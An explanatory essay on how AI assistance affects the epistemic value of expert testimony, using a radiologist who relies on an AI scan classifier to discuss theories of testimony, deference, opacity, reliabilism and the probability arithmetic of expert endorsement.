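# How AI assistance changes what expert testimony and expert judgment are worth

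## What justifies taking an expert's word?

Expert testimony, in or out of court, is a statement that someone who knows far more about a subject than most people asks others to believe on the speaker's word. Much of what people believe about medicine, engineering or law comes from such testimony, because they cannot check it themselves. Suppose a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, tells a patient that a scan shows no cancer. An AI system had already marked the scan as clear, and the radiologist had seen that verdict before forming an opinion. The patient cannot read the scan and hears only the radiologist's conclusion.

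The radiologist in this example had AI assistance, which means any use of an AI system's output in forming or expressing an expert opinion. The system might be an image classifier that sorts scans into suspicious and clear, or a language model that suggests diagnoses or drafts the report. A radiologist who writes down a conclusion before looking at the AI's output also has AI assistance, but that first conclusion is an unaided judgment, which means one formed without having seen any AI output on the question. Whether AI assistance should worry the patient depends on why the patient was right to believe radiologists in the first place. Philosophers have argued about that since at least David Hume in the eighteenth century.

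### Trust with and without evidence

Reductionists hold that a hearer must have positive reasons to think testimony reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony (*Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Trust in speakers then reduces to perception, memory and inference. For example, a patient hears the radiologist, remembers that radiologists have usually been right, and concludes that this one probably is. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading reductionist, has objected to treating testimony as uniform, since people speak far more reliably on some topics than on others. Local reductionists accordingly require reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Their main worry is that, without such a requirement, gullibility would count as justified, and a reader could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger merely because nothing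 counted against the blogger.

According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, C. A. J. Coady rejects reductionism and holds that people can gain knowledge from testimony as directly as they do by perceiving or remembering, without deriving it from those other sources. A hearer may believe by default and needs evidence only to stop believing. Coady argues that nobody could meet the reductionists' demand. To confirm that people generally speak the truth about history or biology, a person would have to check a vast number of facts at first hand or rely on further testimony, which would be circular. Small children also pose a problem for reductionists, since they seem to learn from their parents long before they could have tested their parents' record.

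The two camps disagree less about experts than this suggests. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing vehicle. The driver may well be justified in believing the descriptions, but loses that justification on looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, under either theory, what the patient learns about how the radiologist reached a conclusion affects whether the patient is justified in believing it.

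Both theories treat the speaker more or less as an instrument that gives better or worse readings. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran (2005) argues for the assurance view, on which telling someone something gives them a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. The speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of the statement, and that makes the utterance a reason to believe it. Townsend (2020), in *Trust and commitment in collective testimony*, quotes Moran's description of the speaker as "making himself accountable, conferring a right of complaint on his audience" if the claim is false. Other defenders of the view add that the hearer may pass challenges back to the speaker. When a relative asks how a patient can be so sure of a diagnosis, the patient may fairly refer the relative to the radiologist.

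The standard objection to the view that assurance justifies belief apart from evidence is that an eavesdropper can have the same justification without being assured of anything. If someone overhears a radiologist telling a patient that there is no cancer, and knows as much about the radiologist as the patient does, the eavesdropper seems to have just as good a reason to believe it. This is a serious problem for that view, but not for the more modest idea that people who must answer for their mistakes have a motive to take care, because the eavesdropper can count on that motive too.

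### Deferring instead of thinking for oneself

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig considers a harder case, in which the layperson could not judge the expert's reasons even after hearing them. The layperson has no evidence for the claim, but has good reason to think that the expert has good reason to believe it, because the expert has carried out the inquiry that the question calls for. The layperson may lack the competence to repeat that inquiry, assess its results, or even understand them. Hardwig still counts the layperson's belief as rational. Otherwise, he argues, we would have to call a very large share of beliefs in any complex society irrational, and accept the paradox that people become less rational as their society knows more.

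Hardwig also argues that if B acknowledges A as the expert, B's own judgment on the matter is worse than A's, so it can be rational for B not to think for himself. A person who insisted on thinking independently about everything would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Hardwig considers it sensible to ask other doctors about one's doctor, but this only adds more experts to depend on. He thinks that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and make a diagnosis. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in it.

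Hardwig puts two limits on this deference, which he defines as believing a claim because an expert holds it, without settling it for oneself. First, a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer when the expert has a stake in the answer, is acting in bad faith, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter less among experts, who can test one another's arguments directly. Second, the chain of appeals must end with someone who actually has the evidence. A patient's chain ends with the radiologist if the radiologist examined the scan, but it continues to the AI if the radiologist only repeated the AI's verdict. Writing in 1985, Hardwig had no reason to consider whether the chain could end with a machine.

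### How an outsider can judge an expert

In later work Hardwig described the layperson's trust as at least partly blind. Goldman resisted that word. Laypeople who face two disagreeing experts, he argued, can sometimes have good grounds for preferring one, and he listed five places to look:

- the arguments that each expert gives, both for a view and against the rival's;
- agreement from other experts;
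- appraisals of the expert by other experts, including degrees and professional accreditation;
- evidence of interests or biases;
- the expert's past track record.

An expert's arguments are of limited help to laypeople, who cannot assess much of what the expert says to support a conclusion. Goldman thinks arguments can still help indirectly. A patient who cannot tell a tumour from a blood vessel may notice that one doctor answers every objection while the other answers none, and may infer that the first knows more. Quick and fluent answers are weaker signs, since a well-coached witness can produce them too. Agreement from other experts adds weight only to the extent that they reached their views at least partly independently. On experts' interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations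 reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

An expert's track record may be the best evidence of all, and Goldman argues that people who don't know the answers themselves can still check it, because answers often become public later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right has some way of knowing that others lack. Once outsiders have confirmed a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train and recommend.

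Douven and Kriegeskorte (2025) model this idea in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*. Using a large set of real human probability judgments, they simulated communities whose members gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them. The members learned to defer to the better performers without anyone labelling the experts beforehand, and they learned faster when they shared reputations. This process needs feedback on who was right, and a single patient gets little of it. Goldman concedes that a layperson will only occasionally know an expert's track record. In practice, the patient relies on the hospital and the licensing body to have checked it.

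### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the patient has found a radiologist worth trusting but also has some thoughts about the diagnosis. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons on the question. She adapted this view, called preemption, from the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law may know she is in a hurry, but she does not count that as a reason to run the light. If the authority had believed the opposite, the hearer would have had reason to believe that instead, as *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains. A hearer is entitled to defer in this way if she conscientiously judges that doing so is more likely to yield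 true beliefs than working the matter out alone.

Raz supplied the main argument for taking an expert's word. Suppose a patient is wrong about some range of questions 30 percent of the time and a radiologist 5 percent. The patient gives the radiologist's opinion extra weight but still counts their own. Where the patient ends up agreeing with the radiologist, the patient's error rate falls to the radiologist's. Where the patient's own view wins, the rate stays higher. The patient can match the radiologist everywhere only by setting their own view aside. Zagzebski adds an experiment on guessing which of two lights will flash. If green comes up at random 75 percent of the time, rats that always pick green are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to pick green on 75 percent of the trials, so they can expect to be right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

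Lackey defends the total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is one strong reason to weigh with the others. In her terms, the expert is an advisor. Courts treat expert witnesses this way. Jurors hear experts from both sides and have to weigh what they say, and they would have little to do if an expert's word settled the matter. Lackey makes three points against the argument from track records.

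Lackey objects that if an expert's word replaces the hearer's own reasons, as preemption requires, the hearer cannot recognise absurd advice. Zagzebski allows that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour should stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can only see that the advice is absurd by weighing it against everything else they know about pills, which preemption rules out. Lackey also argues that a hearer who gives the expert's word so much weight that it always wins will have exactly the same record as one who preempts, so Raz's argument does not favour replacing reasons over outweighing them. Finally, she says there are better policies than always following the expert, such as following the expert except when one is certain that the expert is wrong. This seems to hold only for people whose certainty is some evidence that they are right. Raz's argument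 has most force against people who overrate their own judgment, and they are often certain.

Katherine Dormandy, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists with Lackey as an opponent of preemption, focuses on the hearer's own reasons in support of the expert's view. Suppose a hiker who has read up on alpine flowers hears a botanist identify a purple one as a gentian. Under preemption, the hiker would stop relying on the reading and believe on the botanist's word alone. If the botanist then turned out to be a fraud, the hiker would have nothing to support the belief, even though the reading was good. Dormandy thinks reasons against a real authority's view lose their force without any special rule, because the authority has very probably considered them already. Lackey is more guarded. In *To preempt or not to preempt*, she argues that hearers should not adopt a general policy of either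 adding an expert's word to their own reasons or replacing those reasons with it.

Probability makes it easier to see what is in dispute. Write C for the patient's degrees of belief, E for the radiologist's, and H for the claim that the patient has cancer. Deference in its simplest form is the rule

C(H | E(H) = x) = x

On this rule, a hearer who learns that the expert's credence in H is x should also adopt x. Preemption adds that the hearer should stay at x whatever else they have in mind. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 2 percent, but the patient has felt a lump that nobody mentioned to the radiologist. If, among patients with scans like this one, such lumps are five times as common in those with cancer as in those without, the odds rise from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of about 9 percent, and the patient would be wrong to stay at 2 percent. Had the radiologist known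 about the lump, the 2 percent would already have included it, and adjusting the figure would count the lump twice. Much of the dispute over preemption therefore depends on whether the hearer knows something that the expert did not.

The simple rule of adopting an expert's probability as one's own also fails for experts who doubt themselves, if one applies it to every claim. For example, a patient might apply it to the claim that this radiologist is the best judge of this scan. Assuming the claim is true, the patient must give it a probability of 1. But the radiologist may give it only 0.8, and the rule then requires the patient to adopt 0.8 under the same assumption. A weaker rule avoids the contradiction: when one learns that the expert's estimate is at least some value, one's own should be at least that value. Following this rule amounts to being willing to base decisions on the expert's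 probabilities instead of one's own, which makes sense when one expects the expert's to be at least as accurate.

### What AI assistance could change

Taken together, these accounts base a patient's trust in a radiologist on the radiologist's competence, ability to explain and answer questions, accountability, and independence. AI assistance could weaken or strengthen each of these.

On every account that justifies deference as a way of getting the truth, the expert's competence matters. An AI system may raise a radiologist's competence by marking a tumour the radiologist would have missed, or lower it by leading the radiologist to abandon a correct reading. It also makes competence harder for a patient to judge, because a medical degree and a good record from before the software arrived are evidence about the radiologist alone, while the opinion now comes from the radiologist and the software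 together.

Lackey describes an experienced oncologist, Matilda, who is away when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reviews them but has time to tell her only the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer. Matilda then flatly tells the patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know this is true, but considers the assertion improper because an expert has to be in a position to answer questions, and Matilda can't answer any. A radiologist who passes on an AI's conclusion may be no better able to answer questions, while one who uses the AI to find a suspicious spot and then examines it closely may be able to explain more than before.

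Radiologists who use AI remain formally accountable, since they still sign the report and the patient still has someone to complain to. That accountability is a reason to trust the report to the extent that it makes the radiologist more careful. If radiologists come to expect that they can blame the software for an error, they have less reason to look twice. Storing the AI's finding next to the radiologist's could encourage more care, because it would be easier to trace which errors were the radiologist's.

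Independence is the degree to which one judge's errors are unrelated to those of another judge or of the AI. The patient may assume that the radiologist would have spotted a tumour that the software missed. If the radiologist saw the AI's verdict first, that is less certain, though it may still be true. Goldman allows that agreement is worth something when a person hears someone else's opinion, looks for reasons against it that the other never considered, and then agrees. So whether the radiologist saw the AI's verdict first matters less to the patient than what the radiologist would have done if the AI had wrongly marked this scan as clear.

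## When an expert passes on an AI's answer, whose word is it?

A radiologist who repeats an AI's verdict tells the patient something that neither of them has worked out. How far the patient is justified in believing it depends partly on what kind of source the AI is. Philosophers have described such systems as instruments, as a new kind of testifier, and as epistemic authorities, meaning sources better placed than the hearer to find the truth on a subject. The patient and the radiologist have different responsibilities under each description.

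### Instrument, testifier or authority

When a nurse tells a patient that their temperature is 39 degrees, the nurse testifies and the thermometer does not. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, describe this as the standard view, and quote Elizabeth Fricker's remark that nobody counts thermometers, fuel gauges or tree rings as testifying. Sanford Goldberg's reason for drawing the line there is that another system's information processing can extend a person's belief-forming only if it can be assessed by all the standards that apply to beliefs. Goldberg thinks this rules out "mere instruments", such as a thermometer, which can be broken but not careless.

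C. A. J. Coady thinks people are entitled to trust one another by default. If the AI is an instrument, the patient is not entitled to trust it that way, and someone needs grounds for thinking it accurate. Freiman and Miller describe how scientists get such grounds. Early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath, so scientists adjusted them until their readings matched as closely as possible, then used the best ones as the standard for the next generation. The patient relies on someone having done comparable work on the AI, and on the radiologist using it only for the kinds of scan on which it has proved accurate. The radiologist then vouches for both the reading and the fitness of the instrument. A radiologist who cannot tell when the AI is wrong offers the patient less than a nurse with a thermometer does, because the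 nurse can usually tell when it shows an impossible temperature.

Machines that produce sentences fit this description less well. Fricker calls automated airport announcements "fake testimony", but thinks a traveller who discovers that a machine produced one still has good reason to believe it, because it relays what is known. Freiman and Miller propose the term quasi-testimony for such output. They accept that devices can testify under some conditions, and list four differences from people: machines do not assert things playfully or imaginatively, they keep to a script and a context, they make different kinds of errors, and they lack moral worth. Language models have since made the point about scripts out of date. The point about errors still matters to the patient. A small fault in a computer's input can produce a large one in its output, and automatic checks look for irregular data without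 establishing whether the data make sense. A radiologist who is good at spotting a colleague's mistakes may therefore be worse at spotting the AI's.

*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) later developed the idea for chatbots. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) explains that an output counts as AI-testimony if it states or implies a proposition, no human was directly involved in producing it, and it strikes people much as human testimony does. Bell imagines a student who generates several essays with language models and hands in one of them. The professor sees that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because the student picked the essay, it may fall outside the definition. The same could be true of an AI's diagnosis that reaches the patient through a radiologist.

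Others doubt that a new category is needed. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can testify and argues that quasi-testimony is unnecessary. Bell would set the definitions aside and reason about an AI as if it were a human testifier, except where a known difference between them affects the answer. Someone choosing between two AI systems could then ask Goldman's questions about track record, bias and agreement. This seems sensible for questions about reliability, but it works less well for assurance, because Bell lists sincerity and having something to lose among the human features that AI lacks.

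The third description gives the AI the most standing. According to Bell, Rico Hauswald defines an epistemic authority as anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that a person should believe it. Such an authority needs no beliefs or intentions. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age, which reduces authority to reliability. If an AI does have authority, though, the patient may have reason to defer to it directly, and the radiologist's job is then to refer the patient to the right system and check that the question suits it. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that an AI cannot be an expert, because expertise requires understanding, but allows that a person and an AI can together form a hybrid that is both expert and authority. The patient would then be taking the hybrid's word, though a radiologist who only reads out the AI's answer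 presumably does not form a hybrid with it.

In 2026 philosophers argued over whether AI resembles a human expert. Many people have reasoned that a patient rightly trusts a radiologist whose thinking the patient cannot follow, so people may trust an accurate AI on the same terms. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes this, denying that some shared degree of opacity makes experts and AI systems alike "black boxes" that laypeople should trust blindly. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and contend that AI is a new kind of case in which something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

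Boisseau seems to be right about the argument from opacity. The patient trusts the radiologist even though the reasoning is hard to follow, because of the radiologist's training and record, and because other radiologists can follow the reasoning and object to it. But Majszak and Sartori's more modest claim can still hold. An AI could earn trust through its track record, as an astronomer does by predicting eclipses. That trust would not be blind, because it would rest on the record of tests.

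### Lange's case against letting the AI's verdict replace one's own reasons

If some AI systems are authorities, the dispute over preemption applies to them too. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses "AI preemptionism" for the view that a reliable AI authority's output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. The main argument for it, which comes from Raz, is that if the AI reliably does better than the user, mixing in the user's judgment only adds errors. Lange thinks preemption looks even more attractive for AI than for people, since some narrow systems do not tire and face no social or economic pressure. The claim about economic pressure is doubtful, because the companies that sell these systems are under plenty of it.

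Lange nevertheless rejects AI preemptionism. Opacity, the inability of the people relying on a system to follow the steps that led to its output, makes three familiar objections to preemption worse:

- An authority may not know something that the layperson knows. Users of an opaque AI with an impressive record may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account, and so defer more completely than they would to a person.
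- Preemption can keep people attached to a bad authority. People can catch a human authority in a contradiction or a logical error, but Lange argues that AI systems show no hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning. They may also control what else their users see.
- A person who preempts gives up their own grounds for a belief. Human authorities can usually supply others. A doctor who defers to an AI without knowing which features it weighed most heavily gives up medical reasons and gets only a verdict in return.

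Lange's alternative is a total evidence view of AI. In practice, the user defers to the system except in four situations, when they should withhold or revisit deference: the claim lies outside the domain in which developers have validated the system; there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors; a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees; or the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. Lange sees this as an argument for human oversight that does not depend on ethics, because somebody has to notice when an exception applies. Few current systems would qualify as authorities by this standard, though Lange thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close after rigorous clinical validation.

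Lange's rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. In the example of the lump, weighing the evidence gave the patient a new probability, but Lange's rule only determines whether to defer or reconsider. When none of the exceptions applies, the user believes exactly what a preemptionist would. Its main improvement on preemption is the exception for reasons the AI did not consider.

Opacity can make that exception hard to apply. If a classifier receives only the image, a radiologist knows that its output cannot reflect a lump the patient mentioned in conversation, even if nobody can follow its calculations. But when a language model has received the entire medical record, the radiologist may not know whether its answer takes proper account of the lump or misses it. Anyone applying Lange's rule therefore needs to know at least what information the system received.

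The exception for disagreement has a different problem. A radiologist who is clearly less accurate than the AI is not a comparably reliable authority, so their disagreement is no reason to reconsider. If they have no new information either, the rule requires them to defer, even when the AI has made one of its rare mistakes and they can see it on the scan. Lange could count what they see as a reason the AI overlooked, but then almost any disagreement about the scan would qualify, and the rule would rarely require deference.

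Lange's claim that AI systems lack accessible reasoning also needs updating, since many language models now display a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that leads up to the answer. But displaying this text may not reduce deference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that it encourages people to see the model as humanlike and more knowledgeable than they are, and so to defer to it. People learn how far to trust an AI-enabled washing machine by using it, whereas many now treat a chatbot as an authority on what to believe. If that is right, Lange's worry about uncritical deference applies even to systems that appear to explain themselves.

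### Can experts pass on knowledge they do not have?

Suppose the hospital requires staff to report the AI's result, so the radiologist tells the patient that the scan is clear without having an opinion on whether it is. On a traditional view of testimony, the patient cannot learn from the radiologist that the scan is clear, because speakers can only pass on knowledge they have.

Lackey's best-known counterexample, from *Learning from Words* (2008), is a teacher called Stella, a devout creationist who recognises that the scientific evidence supports evolution and thinks she has a duty to teach it. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her, and Lackey argues that they come to know it. Stella herself doesn't know it, because she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that for listeners to gain knowledge, a speaker's statements must be reliable,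 but the speaker need not believe them.

A common reply is that the pupils' knowledge comes from the biologists behind Stella, who do know that humans evolved. Stella only carries it, as the airport loudspeaker does. This reply saves a weaker version of the traditional view, on which somebody in the chain must have the knowledge. But an AI's answer can be a counterexample even to that version. If a system correctly classifies a scan by a pattern that no doctor has identified, nobody knew the answer before the system produced it. In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio asks more generally whether AI systems that have no knowledge or understanding can still generate them for users.

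If Lackey is right, the patient may still learn that the scan is clear even if nobody already knows it. But Stella's pupils have two advantages over the patient. Stella chose what to teach based on the evidence she looked at, so she would presumably teach something else if the evidence changed. She could also answer a pupil who asked how anyone knows. A radiologist who passes on the AI's verdict without believing or understanding it lacks both the knowledge that Matilda, Lackey's oncologist, has and Stella's ability to explain. The radiologist's statement can still be reliable, but all of its reliability comes from the AI and from the people who tested and chose it. Those people know how often the AI is right but have never seen this patient's scan.

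### Taking responsibility for a claim one cannot defend

On Moran's assurance view, the radiologist gives the patient a statement and also takes responsibility for its truth. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine cannot take this responsibility. If machines cannot be responsible for their actions, they cannot be accountable for their outputs either, and those outputs justify belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. Koskinen makes a similar argument about science, where researchers depend on a kind of trust that is possible only between agents who can take responsibility. Scientists can rely on AI but cannot trust it in this sense, and because AI is opaque, their reliance is blind.

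The obvious solution is for the radiologist to accept responsibility. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who hand over intellectual work to AI enhancements such as neural implants remain just as responsible for mistakes in the final product, though they may sometimes share responsibility with the designers. If the same is true of ordinary software, radiologists cannot excuse an error by saying the AI made it.

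However, accepting the blame for an error differs from being able to defend a claim. An insurer who knows nothing about sailing can promise to pay if a ship sinks. The promise helps the shipowner, but it is hardly evidence that the ship is sound unless the insurer inspected it or set the premium according to the risk. Similarly, a radiologist can take responsibility for the AI's verdict without being able to say why it is true. Taking responsibility gives the patient a reason to believe the verdict only if the radiologist can do something to avoid mistakes, such as examining the scan or refusing to use a badly tested system.

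Sparrow et al. also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted. A radiologist could reduce that risk by claiming only what they can defend: that the software marked the scan as clear, that it is right about a certain share of similar scans, and that they checked the scan themselves and found nothing to contradict the software. The patient could then see which part of the claim rests on the radiologist's own examination.

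### What an endorsement adds

How much the radiologist's agreement should raise the patient's confidence is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is right. The catch rate, c, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the radiologist rejects. The false-override rate, f, is the share of its right answers that the radiologist rejects. The radiologist therefore endorses a share 1 − f of the right answers and 1 − c of the wrong ones, so the answer is right and endorsed with probability p(1 − f), and wrong and endorsed with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an endorsed answer is right:

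p/(1 − p) × (1 − f)/(1 − c)

The first fraction is the odds that the AI is right before anyone checks its answer. The second is the factor by which the expert's endorsement multiplies those odds. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and a radiologist rejects 40 percent of its wrong answers and 3 percent of its right ones, her endorsement raises the odds from 9 to 9 × 0.97/0.6, or about 14.6. That is a probability of about 94 percent. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, with several imaginary radiologists.

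| Radiologist | c | f | Right answers endorsed | Wrong answers endorsed | Chance that an endorsed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Rejects a fifth of answers at random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Catches some errors | 0.4 | 0.03 | 873 | 60 | 94% |
| Catches most errors | 0.9 | 0.03 | 873 | 10 | 99% |
| Rejects right answers more often than wrong ones | 0.1 | 0.3 | 630 | 90 | 87.5% |

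A radiologist who accepts every answer an AI gives adds no evidence, however well qualified she is. The same is true of one who often disagrees with the AI but does so as often when it is right as when it is wrong. Goldman proved this for any two people who share a belief. He called the second person a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first if the second is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right, and showed that such agreement provides no further evidence. The radiologist adds evidence only if she is more likely to accept the AI's answer when it is right than when it is wrong.

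An endorsement can be valuable even if the radiologist makes the final answers less accurate overall. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the AI's answer means giving the opposite one. The radiologist who catches 40 percent of errors corrects 40 wrong answers out of 1,000 and spoils 27 right ones, so the two together are right 91.3 percent of the time. If the AI were right 99 percent of the time and c and f stayed the same, the radiologist would correct 4 answers and spoil about 30. Endorsed answers would be right more than 99 percent of the time, but overall accuracy would fall to about 96 percent. The radiologist improves overall accuracy only if c/f is greater than p/(1 − p), a condition that is harder to meet as the AI improves. A hospital could avoid some of this loss by sending rejected answers for further review.

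The formula assumes that every answer is simply right or wrong, that the radiologist either endorses or rejects it, and that the patient has no other evidence. It also assumes that p, c and f describe scans like this patient's, which averages may not. If the AI is right about only 60 percent of difficult scans and the radiologist catches only 10 percent of its errors, with f still at 3 percent, an endorsement raises the probability that the answer is right from 60 to about 62 percent.

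The formula works even if the radiologist and the AI make related errors, because c already reflects any errors they share. But the radiologist's record from before the software arrived is not enough to determine c. A radiologist who finds 80 percent of tumours alone would catch 80 percent of those the AI missed only if their errors were unrelated and the AI's verdict did not sway the radiologist.

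In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that Goldman's argument rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that agreement from someone who is not independent can sometimes count as evidence. This could happen with AI if a radiologist who accepts every answer from a system chose that system after testing several. To a patient who doesn't know how accurate the system is, the choice is evidence that its accuracy is high. Once the patient knows the system's accuracy, the radiologist's agreement about a particular scan adds no further evidence.

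## Can an expert vouch for reasoning that nobody can inspect?

A radiologist who receives an AI's verdict on a scan usually cannot see how the system reached it. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, gave the standard definition of this opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether the result is right. According to *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), this can happen because the steps go by too fast for anyone to see or because there are too many for anyone to check. Humphreys calls opacity "essential" when human limits make it impossible to know all the relevant steps.

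Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016): secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and character of machine learning. A company that keeps its code secret could show it to an examiner, and courts sometimes have to decide whether it must. Someone who cannot read code can ask a programmer. In both cases somebody could follow the steps, so the chain of appeals that Hardwig described can still end with a person who has the evidence. But with the third source, even an engineer who has every number in a large neural network cannot turn them into reasons that a person could weigh, and so is hardly better placed than the radiologist to say why the network marked this scan as clear.

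### Why a correct answer may not be knowledge

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that opacity can deprive doctors of knowledge even when the AI is right. Their example is a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has good evidence that the system is reliable, but AI systems can malfunction, the doctor cannot check this output, and the stakes are high. If the system worked properly this time, the doctor was lucky to end up with a true belief, and a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge.

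The argument relies on what philosophers call a safety condition: a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false. Someone who reads the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true belief, but would have had a false one a minute later. A working clock normally makes the belief safe, and a working AI might seem to do the same. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use a version called Safety*, which considers what could easily go wrong from the doctor's perspective. The doctor cannot tell a sound output from a malfunction, so from that perspective the belief could easily be false.

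This condition may be too strict. Doctors can't recheck most blood tests either, and it would be odd to conclude that they rarely know their patients' results. One difference is that laboratory staff regularly run samples with known values, which tends to expose a faulty machine. The argument is therefore strongest for systems whose failures go unnoticed, such as those that predict risk. If a system gives a patient a 10 percent risk of relapse and the cancer returns, the estimate may still have been right. Checking it requires following a large group of similar patients to see whether about one in ten relapses.

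A patient may not need knowledge to make a sensible decision. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery has excellent reason to think it will lose and should not plan around winning, though many philosophers deny that they know it will lose. Similarly, a patient can reasonably choose a treatment based on a well-tested estimate. But Schmidt and colleagues' argument does mean that the doctor should present the figure as a tested system's estimate rather than as the doctor's own.

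### Trusting a tested record

Durán and Formanek think scientists can be justified in believing a computer's results without following the steps. On their theory, computational reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a computer process that tends to produce true results. They borrow the idea from Goldman, who illustrated it with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, which isn't true of a lucky cup from an unreliable machine.

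They list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program correctly carries out the intended mathematics and that its results match the real world;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result;
- a history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. They also require researchers to have reasons for trusting the checks themselves, which leads to a chain of methods used to justify trust in other methods. They admit they cannot say where this chain ends. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, likewise replies to Koskinen that trust in AI-based science does not require full transparency.

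A high test score is not enough to justify believing a system's output, however. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that two computer scientists built in 2016 to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, on which 1 means perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 means guessing. When the researchers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photos. Durán still denies that its output could justify believing that someone is a criminal, since nothing else we know supports inferring criminality from a face. A reliabilist can explain this, because the score shows only that the network separated these photos, and the two groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with crime. Justification also requires reasons to expect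 the same success elsewhere, and Durán looks for them in technical performance, scientific practice and open criticism by other researchers.

The philosopher Alex John London has made a similar case for evidence over explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders although nobody is certain why it works. Evidence from patients justifies these prescriptions. London thinks AI should meet the same standard, and that doctors should use each system only for tasks researchers have shown it performs accurately. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) treats the comparison with lithium as an important objection to the view that doctors should avoid opaque AI.

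The comparison between AI and lithium is good but limited. A doctor who prescribes lithium can measure its level in the blood and see whether the patient improves, but one who sends a patient home because an AI found no tumour may not find out for years whether the AI was right. Lithium also stays the same, whereas a software company can change its product overnight. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. An experienced user may then be relying on the previous version's track record.

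### Patients unlike the test cases

Suppose developers test a system on 1,000 scans and it gets 950 right. Twenty of the scans show metal implants, and the system gets 12 of those wrong. Its error rate is 60 percent on scans with implants and just under 4 percent (38 out of 980) on the rest. A radiologist who tells a patient with an implant that the system is wrong 5 percent of the time is quoting an average that is correct for the whole test but doesn't apply to that patient. If the test had included no scans with implants, it would provide no direct evidence about this patient.

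Narrowing the comparison group can leave too little data. If the patient has an implant, is over 80 and was scanned on an old machine, perhaps only one test case, or none, will match. The radiologist then has to choose between a broad group with plenty of data and a narrow one with very little. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Choosing well requires knowing which differences affect the system's accuracy, which is hard when its reasoning can't be inspected. The implant might have no effect, while a scanner setting that no human would notice has a large one.

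Even if the system performs equally well on every patient, the chance that its verdict is right depends on how common the disease is. Suppose it detects 90 percent of cancers and correctly clears 95 percent of healthy people.

| Group of 1,000 patients | Cancers | Cancers marked as clear | Healthy people marked as clear | Chance that a "clear" verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General screening | 10 | 1 | about 940 | about 0.1% |
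| Referred with worrying symptoms | 300 | 30 | 665 | about 4.3% |
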